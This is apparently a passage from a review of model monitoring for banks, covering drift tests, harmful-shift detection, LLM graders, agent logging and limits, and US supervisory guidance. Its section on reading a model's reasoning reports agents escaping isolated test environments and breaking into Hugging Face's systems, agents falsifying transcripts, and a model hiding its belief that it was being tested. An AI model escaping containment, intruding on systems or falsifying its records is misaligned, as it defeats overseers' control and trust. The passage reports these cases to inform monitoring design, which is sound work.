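- the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test
- MMD and LSDD, two methods that compare all the inputs at once
- adversarial validation, which trains a second model to tell new records from old ones and raises an alarm if its AUC reaches 0.6

The table shows the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30, over five repetitions.

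| Records per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

PSI raised more false alarms than sampling theory predicts. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) builds on a result by Yurdakul and Naranjo. With N baseline cases, M live cases and no drift, PSI × NM / (N + M) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of bins. For Singh's settings, this implies the following numbers of alarm days.

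| Records per day | Predicted, one input | Predicted, any of 14 independent inputs | Singh's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.5 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 1.6 |

With 50 records a day, the number of inputs is enough to explain an alarm almost every day. With 100 or more it is not, and the extra alarms most likely come from sparse bins, because the approximation assumes that every bin holds a reasonable number of cases. Suppose 2% of people in the baseline have a certain type of job. A batch of 100 will contain none of them about 13% of the time. PSI would then include the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, so the software might replace the zero with a tiny share. If that share is 0.0001%, this one bin adds 0.198 to PSI, almost the entire limit, while a share of 0.01% adds 0.105.

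Other common fixes are to leave out the empty bin's term or to merge bins. Ba instead recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that works with empty bins. Singh does not report how the experiment handled empty bins, or how it combined 14 inputs into one daily alarm, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

Singh recommends using PSI only with batches of more than about 200 records. That figure depends on the bins, inputs and limit in this experiment, so a bank would do better to calculate a limit from its own numbers. With ten bins, one input and a 5% false-alarm rate, Ba's formula gives a limit of 0.34 for 50 live cases and a baseline of 30,000. For 4,000 live cases and a baseline of 10,000, the limit is 0.006, which is low enough to trigger alarms for real changes far too small to matter.

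The formula also has to allow for chance variation in the baseline. Ba calculates that a bank comparing two equal-sized months of data using five bins will get false alarms 31.5% of the time instead of 5% if it treats the first month as exact.

### A correction that changed nothing

A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Singh reports that this substantially reduced false alarms but made the detectors less sensitive. The paper's tables support neither claim. For the KS test, LSDD and MMD, the number of false alarms is the same with and without the correction at all ten batch sizes. The table of results with drift has no corrected rows, so it cannot show a loss of sensitivity.

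The paper's threshold of 0.007 is also wrong. Dividing 0.05 by 14 inputs gives about 0.0036, and 0.007 would be right for seven inputs. MMD and LSDD don't need the threshold divided, because each compares all 14 inputs in a single test.

The uncorrected tests raised suspiciously few false alarms. One test a day at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days out of 30, but averaged over the ten batch sizes, MMD raised one on 0.2 days and LSDD on 0.3. Fourteen independent KS tests at that level would produce an alarm on about 15 days if any one of them could trigger it, but the highest figure in the paper is 0.4. A 1% level would give MMD and LSDD about 0.3 alarm days, close to what Singh found, so the experiment may have applied a stricter level to both the corrected and uncorrected versions by mistake. If so, the correction could still work as Singh describes, but the paper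 would have no valid uncorrected results to compare it with.

### Detecting drift that is really there

Singh also gradually shifted the ages in the data over ten days, with 200 records a day. The table shows the share of those days on which each detector raised an alarm.

| Size of shift | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS test | 30% | 68% | 86% | 90% |
| PSI | 40% | 66% | 74% | 84% |
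| LSDD | 8% | 48% | 64% | 74% |
| Adversarial validation | 0% | 0% | 28% | 46% |
| MMD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The KS test detected more of the large shifts than any other method and raised few false alarms. It took an average of 7.4 days to detect the smallest shift and two days to detect the largest. MMD missed every shift at its default settings, perhaps because it pools 14 inputs, which makes a change in one hard to detect. These results do not establish a general ranking, because only one input changed and a detector with a looser limit would have found more drift but also raised more false alarms. Singh did not measure whether the shift made any model's predictions worse.

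A limit that suits one population may also fail in another. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, monitored the difference in a model's performance between commercially insured patients and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It used a CUSUM monitor, which adds up deviations from the normal value and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. In one group of patients, the monitor missed some of the drift the researchers added but almost never raised a false alarm, while in another it caught all the drift but raised false alarms. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no default limit. Operators should decide how many false alarms they can accept, then set the limit using stable data from their own population, and repeat this when the population changes.

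### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Researchers at the US bank J.P. Morgan tried to detect only harmful shifts, without waiting for outcomes, in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a second model to predict, from a case's inputs, how large the first model's error will be.
2. Use old cases with known outcomes to choose a cut-off that separates most large errors from small ones.
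3. Track the share of live cases whose predicted error is above the cut-off.
4. Raise an alarm if that share has risen by more than chance would explain, using a version of the sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas.

The second model can be inaccurate as long as it usually ranks cases with large errors above those with small ones. The first tests of the method used artificial shifts in four public data sets, including one on home-equity credit. They left most of a group of people out of the training data but included that group in the simulated live data. The method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

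The second experiment used natural shifts. For each US state, the researchers trained a model on 2014 census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and to years up to 2018. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 1%. On average, the method raised an alarm about 430 cases after the shift began. A bank with 4,000 applications a month would receive that many in about three days.

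The method still missed half of the harmful shifts. Many of these may have been concept shifts, which were usually the main cause of large drops in accuracy from one place to another in the WhyShift experiments. The method calculates its predicted errors from inputs alone, so it would not detect a pure concept shift.

Its low rate of false alarms may not carry over to a bank either. The guarantee assumes that cases with small errors do not cross the cut-off more often after release, which was true in only about half of the tests. In the other half, the share of these cases crossing the cut-off often rose by less than one percentage point. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common harmful shifts are. Suppose 500 of 1,000 shifts are harmful. The method would detect 240 of them, and if 2% of its alarms were false, it would raise about five alarms for harmless shifts. If only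 50 of the 1,000 were harmful, the same rates would produce 24 correct alarms and about nine false ones, so more than a quarter of the alarms would be false.

The J.P. Morgan researchers also compared their method with Detectron, which trains a classifier to agree with the original model on old data but disagree with it on live data. Strong disagreement triggers an alarm. With about 8,600 live cases from health survey data, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their method detected 74% of harmful shifts, and 4% of its alarms were false.

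This comparison may be unfair to Detectron. In 1,700 trials of 100 cases each, it raised 1,126 alarms before any shift had begun. A statistical test should keep such false alarms to a low, preset rate, so the setup may not have suited Detectron. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) makes the broader criticism that methods based on disagreement or on input shifts offer no guarantee against alarms for harmless changes.

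### The dispute over input-drift alerts

Critics argue that input-drift alerts respond to harmless changes and miss concept shift. Defenders reply that a bank cannot wait a year for outcomes. The experiments partly support both arguments.

The J.P. Morgan experiments give some support to the first criticism. Of their 7,273 artificial shifts, even a test that used the true errors found only 2,971 (41%) harmful. Some of the others may have done harm too small for the test to detect. Similarly, in Tiwari's study of LendingClub loans, the PSI of card utilisation more than tripled while the model's ranking ability held steady.

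The false alarms in Singh's experiment are weaker evidence for this criticism, because nothing had changed. A limit suited to the number of cases could prevent most of those alarms, but the bank could not use it to tell whether a real change was harmful.

The criticism about concept shift is stronger, because theory and experiments both show that it can occur without a detectable change in the inputs. Few monitors test for it directly. Naveed and colleagues found that input drift was among the most commonly monitored properties, but only two of their 94 sources monitor concept shift.

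The best evidence for monitoring inputs concerns faulty data. LinkedIn monitored inputs and found faults worth fixing, and *Validation is not enough* linked worsening predictions in hospitals to missing and late data. It would make little sense for a lender to wait for borrowers to default before discovering a broken income feed. The J.P. Morgan results suggest that monitoring inputs can also give early warning of some harmful changes in the population.

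However, missed first payments and early arrears also appear long before outcomes are complete, so an input alert usually reveals a change in customers only a few months earlier, not a year. That can still matter, since a bank making 2,000 loans a month would make 6,000 more in three months.

Alerts that nobody trusts are of little use, and deciding when to send one is hard. An engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) had trouble working out when data-quality measures should trigger an alert. The evidence supports investigating after an input-drift alert, but not rebuilding a model because of that alert alone.

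### What a decisive field trial would measure

None of these experiments measured whether input-drift alerts led to better lending decisions. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking both flagged and unflagged cases against later outcomes, which would reveal missed failures as well as false alarms. They also want evaluations to measure staff effort and business results.

A field trial could test input-drift alerts by randomly dividing a large number of live credit models into two groups. Staff would see the alerts for one group, while the system would only record them for the other. Checks for faulty data and early arrears would continue for every model. The second group is necessary because responding to an alert can make it impossible to tell whether the alert was right, for example if the bank stops lending to the applicants concerned.

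Once the outcomes were complete, the trial would measure:

- how many alerts preceded a real decline in ranking ability or calibration
- how many real declines had no alert
- how much earlier each correct alert came than the first warning from arrears
- how many hours staff spent on each alert
- whether the group with visible alerts had smaller losses without rejecting more applicants who would have repaid

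The trial would have to be large. Suppose 10% of models have a harmful decline in a year. A trial of 200 models would then include about 20 declines, and if alerts preceded half of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 28% to 72%. With 2,000 models, the range would be 43% to 57%. Few banks have that many credit models, so several lenders would probably have to pool their results.

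## Monitoring language models and agents

If a language model tells a customer the wrong fee, an employee can find the mistake the same day by checking the price list, whereas a bank may not find out for a year that a credit model misjudged a borrower. However, someone has to read the language model's answers, which takes time.

Suppose the bank rents a language model from a supplier and uses it in a customer-service assistant. The assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, looks up the bank's documents to answer questions, and can start a refund. It is harder to monitor than a credit model for several reasons:

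- Many differently worded answers can be right, so the bank can't compare each answer with a single correct one.
- The same question can produce different answers even when nothing has changed.
- Customers can ask about anything, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that people's questions and expectations keep changing as they gain experience with a model.
- The supplier may update the model without the bank's doing anything.

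The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held workshops on monitoring in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results along with a review of 87 papers. Participants described a lack of trusted standards, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The report lists problems and open questions but does not test solutions. Naveed and colleagues find that evidence on whether monitoring works is especially weak for generative AI, where most of it comes from vendors' claims and other sources outside academic journals.

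### Detecting a supplier's update

*AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that follows an instruction to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update to the model, it sometimes ignores the instruction. The software reports no error, and the problem continues for weeks before anyone identifies the pattern. Rerunning a fixed set of prompts every day could reveal such a change sooner.

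The bank might write 200 prompts with checkable results, such as a question about a fee or a request for a refund that the rules don't allow. It runs each prompt ten times to create a baseline. It then runs each one once a day and checks the facts and actions in the reply, ignoring the wording.

Suppose 180 prompts pass all ten baseline runs. Some may still fail occasionally, since that result is compatible with a true pass rate as low as 74%. If each prompt passes 99% of the time, about two will fail on an ordinary day, and seven or more will fail by chance about once a year. An alarm set at seven failures would catch an update that broke nine prompts, but would probably miss an update that broke only two. When the bank changes a fee, it also has to change the expected answer, and it should record that decision.

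A cheaper test looks for any change in the model, whether or not it affects customers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some suppliers reveal the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these as follows:

1. Send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. Do this ten times.
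2. Repeat the ten requests later.
3. Average each token's log probability within each batch, and calculate the average absolute difference between the two batches.
4. Shuffle all 20 replies into two random groups many times, and count how often the difference is at least as large. If this rarely happens, the model or the system running it has probably changed.

The shuffling is necessary because log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. On 290 altered versions of five small open models, the method separated altered models from the originals with an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for repeating 100 algebra questions. At the prices the researchers used, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with the single letter and $332 with the algebra questions.

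Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 live services from ten suppliers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The method does not show what changed or whether the answers got worse, so the bank could use it to decide when to run extra prompts. It also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, provide them. Without them, the bank can compare replies, as *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does with a fixed set of ordinary prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the choice of method as a trade-off between false alarms, missed changes and the cost of repeated requests.

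*AI Assurance* calls continuous prompt tests the only reliable defence against drift. That seems overstated when the aim is only to detect a change, since the single letter did this well. But the bank still needs prompts with known answers to learn whether the change matters.

To find the cause, the bank should record which versions of the model, instructions, documents and tools were used in each conversation. If the supplier updates the model in the same week that the bank rewrites the instructions, either change could explain a rise in failures. *AI Assurance* considers this combination the riskiest kind of change and recommends testing each part alone before testing them together. If the supplier still offers the old model, the bank can run its fixed prompts on each model, old and new, with each set of instructions, old and new. Many suppliers offer a fixed version, but Chauvin and colleagues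 point out that customers have no practical way to verify that it stays the same.

### Checking documents and answers separately

Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant what it costs to send money abroad. The fee is $15 on the current price list and $10 on last year's. The assistant first searches for a relevant document and then writes an answer, and either step can fail.

| Document found | Answer | Fault |
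|---|---|---|
| Current list | $15 | None |
| Current list | $10 | The model ignored or misread the document |
| Last year's list | $10 | The search found the wrong document |
| None | $15 | The search failed, but the answer happened to be right |

Checking only the answer doesn't show which of the two causes produced the $10 answer, and it misses the failed search behind the last $15 answer. After the next price change, that failure could lead the model to keep answering $15. Naveed and colleagues therefore recommend measuring search quality and answer quality separately. The bank can keep a list of questions, each with the document that answers it, and count how often the search finds that document. It can then check whether the documents found support each statement in the answer.

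### Correcting a grading model's errors

Fixed prompts cover only the questions the bank has thought of, so it also needs to grade live conversations. People can grade a sample, and a second language model can grade many more. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues prefer a grader from a different model family, which may be less likely to share the assistant's mistakes.

The grader makes mistakes too. By comparing its verdicts with people's, the bank might find that it flags 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. If b is the true share of bad answers, then:

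share flagged = 0.90 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b)

Suppose the grader flags 6.7% of all answers. Solving for b gives:

b = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%

Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are bad, and an LLM grader flags 180 of them along with 490 of the 9,800 good answers. The grader's flags put the rate of bad answers at 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%, and nearly three quarters of the flagged answers are fine. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general formula for correcting this rate, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for choosing which cases humans grade so that the interval is narrower.

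When bad answers are rare, the corrected figure depends heavily on how often the grader flags good ones. If the grader really flags 6% of good answers, the same 6.7% implies that only 0.8% of answers are bad. If it flags 7%, the formula gives a negative rate. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where a grader checked whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, people had found only three items that did not exist, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

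People would have to grade about 2,000 good answers to measure the 5% to within about one percentage point. If they instead graded 2,000 randomly chosen answers, the bank could estimate the 2% bad rate directly to within about 0.6 points. The corrected figure would be accurate only to within about 1.1 points, so the bank would do better to use the human grades alone.

The grader is more useful for detecting changes in the bad rate. If that rate rises from 2% to 3%, the flagged share rises from 6.7% to 7.55%. With 10,000 graded answers a day, the bank could detect the increase within a few days, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same.

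A supplier's update can change those error rates by changing how the assistant writes. Suppose the new answers are longer and the grader now flags 6% of good answers. The flagged share rises to about 7.7%, and the old correction gives a bad rate of 3.2%, although the true rate is still 2%. After an update, the bank needs new human grades before it can trust the correction again.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case of this problem. A grader flagged wrong biology answers 38 percentage points more often than correct ones when Qwen 2.5 wrote them, but only 9 points more often when Gemma 3 did. Correcting both models' biology results with error rates measured on one model's answers led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. In mathematics, the graders' error rates differed less between the two models.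 In simulations, Fiedler got steadier results from a method that starts with the human grades and uses the grader only to refine them, much like the correction for a fraud model's error rate.

Even a good grader can leave too much uncertainty about rare failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model matched the reference labels on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then corrected its results for 65,704 pairs, assuming these error rates were the same throughout. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 9%, a range far too wide for a bank trying to measure a 2% failure rate.

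Individual verdicts can be unreliable even when the overall rate is accurate. In the catalogue study, the grader made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. Because these partly cancelled out, the overall rate was only 4 percentage points too low. Errors do not cancel out when a bank acts on a single verdict, such as by punishing an employee or reversing a refund.

### Sampling for rare harm

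Suppose staff can grade 600 of the 300,000 conversations in a month. The assistant starts a refund in 1% of conversations, and 5% of those refunds are wrong, which makes 150 wrong refunds a month. A random sample of 600 would contain about six refunds and have about a 74% chance of including no wrong ones.

If staff instead choose 300 conversations with refunds and 300 without, they can expect to find about 15 wrong refunds. They might also find six bad answers among the other conversations, a rate of 2%. The raw failure rate in this sample is 21 out of 600, or 3.5%. To estimate the overall rate in live use, the bank weights each group by its real share:

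overall rate = 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 5% = 2.03%

The wrong refunds barely affect the overall rate, so the bank should report them separately. It can also sample more heavily from conversations about fraud, deaths or customers who can't pay their debts. It still needs a random sample of ordinary conversations, because serious problems can occur where nobody expected them.

Staff can find other cases through complaints, but these are a biased sample. Customers may complain if the bank refuses a refund they are owed, but few will complain about receiving one they aren't owed. Some won't realise that an answer was wrong. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who respond are often unhappy. Favourable ratings can also mislead, as they did with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

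The bank should also count how often employees override the assistant. A rise may mean that the assistant has become worse, or that a new team checks more carefully. Reading a sample of the overridden cases can show which.

### Recording and limiting actions

An assistant that uses tools is an agent, and its final message can hide what it did. Naveed and colleagues warn that a correct answer can follow an unsafe action, and that a normal-looking response can conceal a task that the agent only partly completed. They recommend monitoring every step. For a customer whom a shop has charged $40 twice, the record might look like this:

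| Step | Action | Result | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up card payments | Two payments of $40 to the same shop | Customer has logged in |
| 2 | Look up refund rules | Current rules found | Document is up to date |
| 3 | Start a refund of $80 | Refund blocked | Amount exceeds the duplicate payment |
| 4 | Pass the case to an employee | Employee refunds $40 | Override recorded |

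Each log entry should include the time, the exact request to the tool, the tool's reply and the software versions. Rao and colleagues report that logs are often scattered across systems, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened. If every system stores the same identification number for a conversation, the bank can piece the steps together.

The refund software should enforce the limits, because a language model may not follow a limit that appears only in its instructions. The bank might cap each refund at $100, allow only one refund per payment, and limit the daily total to $8,000. On a normal day, the assistant makes 100 refunds averaging $40, or $4,000. If a fault makes it refund $90 to everyone who mentions a late delivery, each refund is below the individual cap, but the daily limit stops the assistant after at most 88 of them. Employees then handle further requests, so some legitimate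 customers have to wait.

Fixed rules like these can catch errors that a grader misses, as one did in Im's tests of airline and retail agents. But a rule can only catch the problems its designers anticipated. A refund may satisfy every limit and still go to a customer who isn't entitled to it, so employees also need to check a sample of completed refunds.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish a measure of how well they oversee their agents' actions. A bank could similarly track the share of its assistant's actions that it records and the share it can stop before they take effect.

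### Reading a model's reasoning and internal activity

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check this text for signs of trouble. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of written reasoning was not running at the time. According to OpenAI, the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This suggests that such monitors can be valuable, but OpenAI made the estimate after the event.

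Henry also reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. A bank should therefore take its record of refunds from the refund software rather than from what the assistant reports, and store that record where the assistant can't change it.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that models may do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

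Researchers are developing monitors that read a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it calculates while processing text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate this activity into words using two copies of the model. One copy turns the numbers into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction accurate.

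This training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative during training. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on this kind of translation in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

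A bank that rents a closed model usually can't see the model's internal activity, but it could apply such methods to an open model that it runs itself. Banks are taking an interest in this. For example, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) is an interview with two Barclays specialists about their method for monitoring AI through its internal workings. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that developers have the deepest technical access, while outsiders often see failures that controlled tests miss. A bank's contract could therefore require the supplier to report relevant alerts, and the bank could report failures in return.

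### Human review, privacy and cost

**Human review.** Reading all 10,000 daily conversations at three minutes each would take 500 hours, the work of more than 60 full-time employees. Rao and colleagues cite the concern that people can't keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. The usual response is to have software check every conversation and people review only samples and serious cases. Grading 600 conversations a month would take 30 hours.

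Reviewers can also become less careful. An employee who sees 95 correct refunds for every five wrong ones may stop looking closely. The bank can measure this by adding refunds it knows are wrong to the approval queue and counting how many the employee rejects, while making sure none of them are paid. It should also hide the grader's verdict until the employee has decided. In the catalogue study, people could see the grader's verdict while they labelled items, and the paper acknowledges that this may have biased them towards agreeing with it.

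Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, have questioned how much human review of AI output achieves. They suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than such review. For the refund assistant, this would mean a named manager is accountable for the losses and has the authority to switch the assistant off, even if another employee approved each refund.

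**Privacy.** Conversations may contain account numbers or mention an illness that explains a missed payment. The bank can mask identifying details, restrict who can read the text and delete it after a set period, while keeping refund records longer. It can also use tools that report only overall patterns, such as a rise in complaints about one fee.

This protection makes faults harder to investigate. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Privacy rules limited Anthropic's engineers when they investigated the decline in the quality of Claude's answers in 2025. The bank could ask customers who complain for permission to read the full conversation, but this would not help with faults that customers don't notice.

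Some workshop participants said organisations may avoid monitoring because it is expensive, but automatic grading need not be the main expense. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, grading a 3,000-token conversation with a 100-token verdict costs about one cent, or about $100 a day for all 10,000 conversations. Grading long agent tasks costs more because there is more text to process, but simple limits on actions remain cheap.

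Human grading is harder to reduce, because the bank needs new grades when the model changes. Grading 2,000 answers takes about 100 hours. In Chauvin and colleagues' data, the supplier whose services changed most often averaged 2.2 suspected changes per service a year. At that rate, repeating the full exercise after each change would take about 220 hours a year. To save some of that time, the bank could first run its fixed prompts and grade a smaller sample, then repeat the full exercise only if the results differed from the baseline.

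## What financial supervisors have written

Supervisors inspect how banks manage their models and publish guidance on managing them well. This guidance shows what supervisors ask for, but it is weak evidence of what works. The US agencies based theirs on supervisory experience and industry comments, and did not compare losses at banks that followed the advice with losses at banks that ignored it.

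### The US guidance of 2011

For 15 years the main US text was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7 after the letter that carried it. OCC guidance from 2000 had concentrated on validation. The 2011 text also covered how banks build, use and govern models. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, and the three agencies replaced it in April 2026.

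The 2011 guidance called for developers to test a model with extreme inputs and under conditions outside the ordinary range, to find the boundaries within which it works. It also called for them to change several inputs at once, because changing one at a time can miss how inputs interact. If a model proved unreliable in some conditions, managers were supposed to modify it, rely on it less, limit its use or replace it.

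The agencies linked these tests to monitoring. If a model works well only within a certain range, the bank should watch for live cases near or beyond its limits. Suppose tests show that the bank's credit model gives sensible predictions for monthly incomes between $800 and $40,000. The bank can check applicants' incomes on the day they apply. If 3% fall outside that range, compared with 0.5% in testing, the bank has reason to distrust six times as large a share of the model's predictions.

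Ongoing monitoring, as the Federal Reserve and OCC described it, included process verification and benchmarking. In process verification, the bank checks that data are still accurate and complete, that the code is correct and that only approved staff can change it. In benchmarking, it compares the model with another model or data source. The agencies warned that close agreement between the two can give false comfort. For example, two credit models fitted to the same good years could both underestimate defaults in a recession.

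Banks also had to study overrides. According to the guidance, a high rate of overrides often means that the model needs revision, as does a pattern of overrides that improve results. Suppose a model predicts an average default risk of 25% for 200 applicants and would reject them, but underwriters approve them. If only 12 (6%) default, the underwriters evidently took account of something that the model leaves out.

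The agencies did not expect staff to report every fault, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. If a software error lowers predicted risks, loan officers who earn commission will see more approvals and may not complain, though they would complain within days if an error raised predicted risks. So the agencies also wanted criticism from people outside the business line.

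The agencies included back-testing in outcomes analysis, the comparison of forecasts with actual outcomes. A bank back-tests a model by comparing its forecasts with results from a period not used to build it, measured over the same length of time as the forecasts. The agencies' example was value-at-risk, a forecast of the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only rarely. If losses should exceed the forecast on 1% of days, a bank should see about 2.5 such losses in 250 trading days. The agencies also wanted banks to check whether these losses cluster. Three in one week suggest that the model adapts too slowly to a turbulent market, even if the yearly count looks normal.

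For models with long forecast periods, the agencies asked for "early warning" measures that start very soon after release, in addition to back-tests. They also asked for a review of every model at least once a year. Without early measures, the first annual review of the bank's credit model would detect only a large decline, because only the first month of loans will have complete outcomes by then.

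The guidance called for a bank that adjusted a model to test the old and new versions against the same outcomes. If the new version did no better, it probably needed further changes or a redesign before it replaced the old one.

### What changed in April 2026

The three federal agencies issued the replacement, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. They kept the main ideas, including independent criticism, monitoring and the comparison of forecasts with outcomes. They mostly replaced the 2011 text's statements of what banks "should" do with descriptions of what "sound practice" involves, and cut the length by about half.

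| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones; simple arithmetic and fixed rules are excluded |
| Extreme inputs | Test them to find where the model stops working | No mention |
| Early-warning measures | Use them for models with long forecast periods | No mention |
| Overrides | Record them and analyse their results | No mention |
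| Review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Results that stay outside the accepted range | Redevelop the model | Consider an adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment |
| Banks addressed | All that the two agencies supervised, in proportion to size and model use | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

Some of these changes make the text more accurate. The 2026 text allows for recalibration, which can be enough if a model still ranks borrowers well. A fixed annual review also does not suit some models. A fraud model, for example, may need checking every week. Dropping early-warning measures is harder to justify for lending, where they are often the only evidence about outcomes in a model's first year.

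The Federal Reserve describes monitoring as a check on whether a model still performs as expected after changes in products, customers, data or markets. A good plan also covers the limitations developers already know about and the steps for dealing with problems, before and after approval. How often a bank monitors depends on the kind of model, its importance and the arrival of new data. Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 text names a drift measure such as PSI, sets an alarm limit or specifies what the baseline should contain, so two banks could follow either text and still monitor quite differently.

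A model's importance, which the agencies call materiality, depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the model, for example the size of the loan portfolio it covers. The agencies generally see more risk in models whose purpose is to help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. For a less important model, a bank may only need to list it, monitor it and notice if it becomes more important.

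Banks should also consider their models together, because several can fail for the same reason. Suppose ten minor models each cover $50 million of loans and all get borrowers' income figures from one supplier. Each model looks unimportant on its own, but a fault in the supplier's data would affect $500 million of lending.

Both texts allow a bank to use a model before validation is complete, but for different reasons. In 2011 the agencies were addressing cases where validation was not feasible, for example because a new product had produced too little data. The bank had to document this and add other safeguards. The Federal Reserve now gives the example of an urgent business need, and also wants the bank to tell those affected about the model's limitations. Closer monitoring, one of the controls it suggests, is a poor substitute for validation when outcomes take a year to become known. A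 limit on the model's use works immediately. For example, a bank that lets an unvalidated model decide only 200 loans of $10,000 each can lose at most $2 million on them.

The $30 billion threshold is also new. The Federal Reserve had applied the 2011 guidance "as appropriate" to every bank it supervised. A smaller bank can still fall within the new guidance if it has many complex models or activities unusual for a community bank. For instance, a $10 billion bank that makes most of its loans online using its own model would have good reason to follow it.

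The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the new guidance to national banks and withdrew both a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models and the OCC's handbook on model risk. It also refers to the OCC's 2025 statement to community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year.

Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring the new guidance. A footnote adds that they may still act if weak management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. For example, an examiner could object if a lack of monitoring led a bank to lend recklessly.

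The legal status of the old guidance, SR 11-7, was also disputed. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in the trade newspaper American Banker, reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That Act requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, which can overturn them. It does not make guidance enforceable against a bank, so the finding is weaker evidence of the guidance's legal force than the article suggests.

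### Generative AI and the OCC's examiners

The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to decide on suitable controls under their own risk management. The guidance therefore covers the bank's credit model but not its customer-service assistant. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", focusing particularly on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

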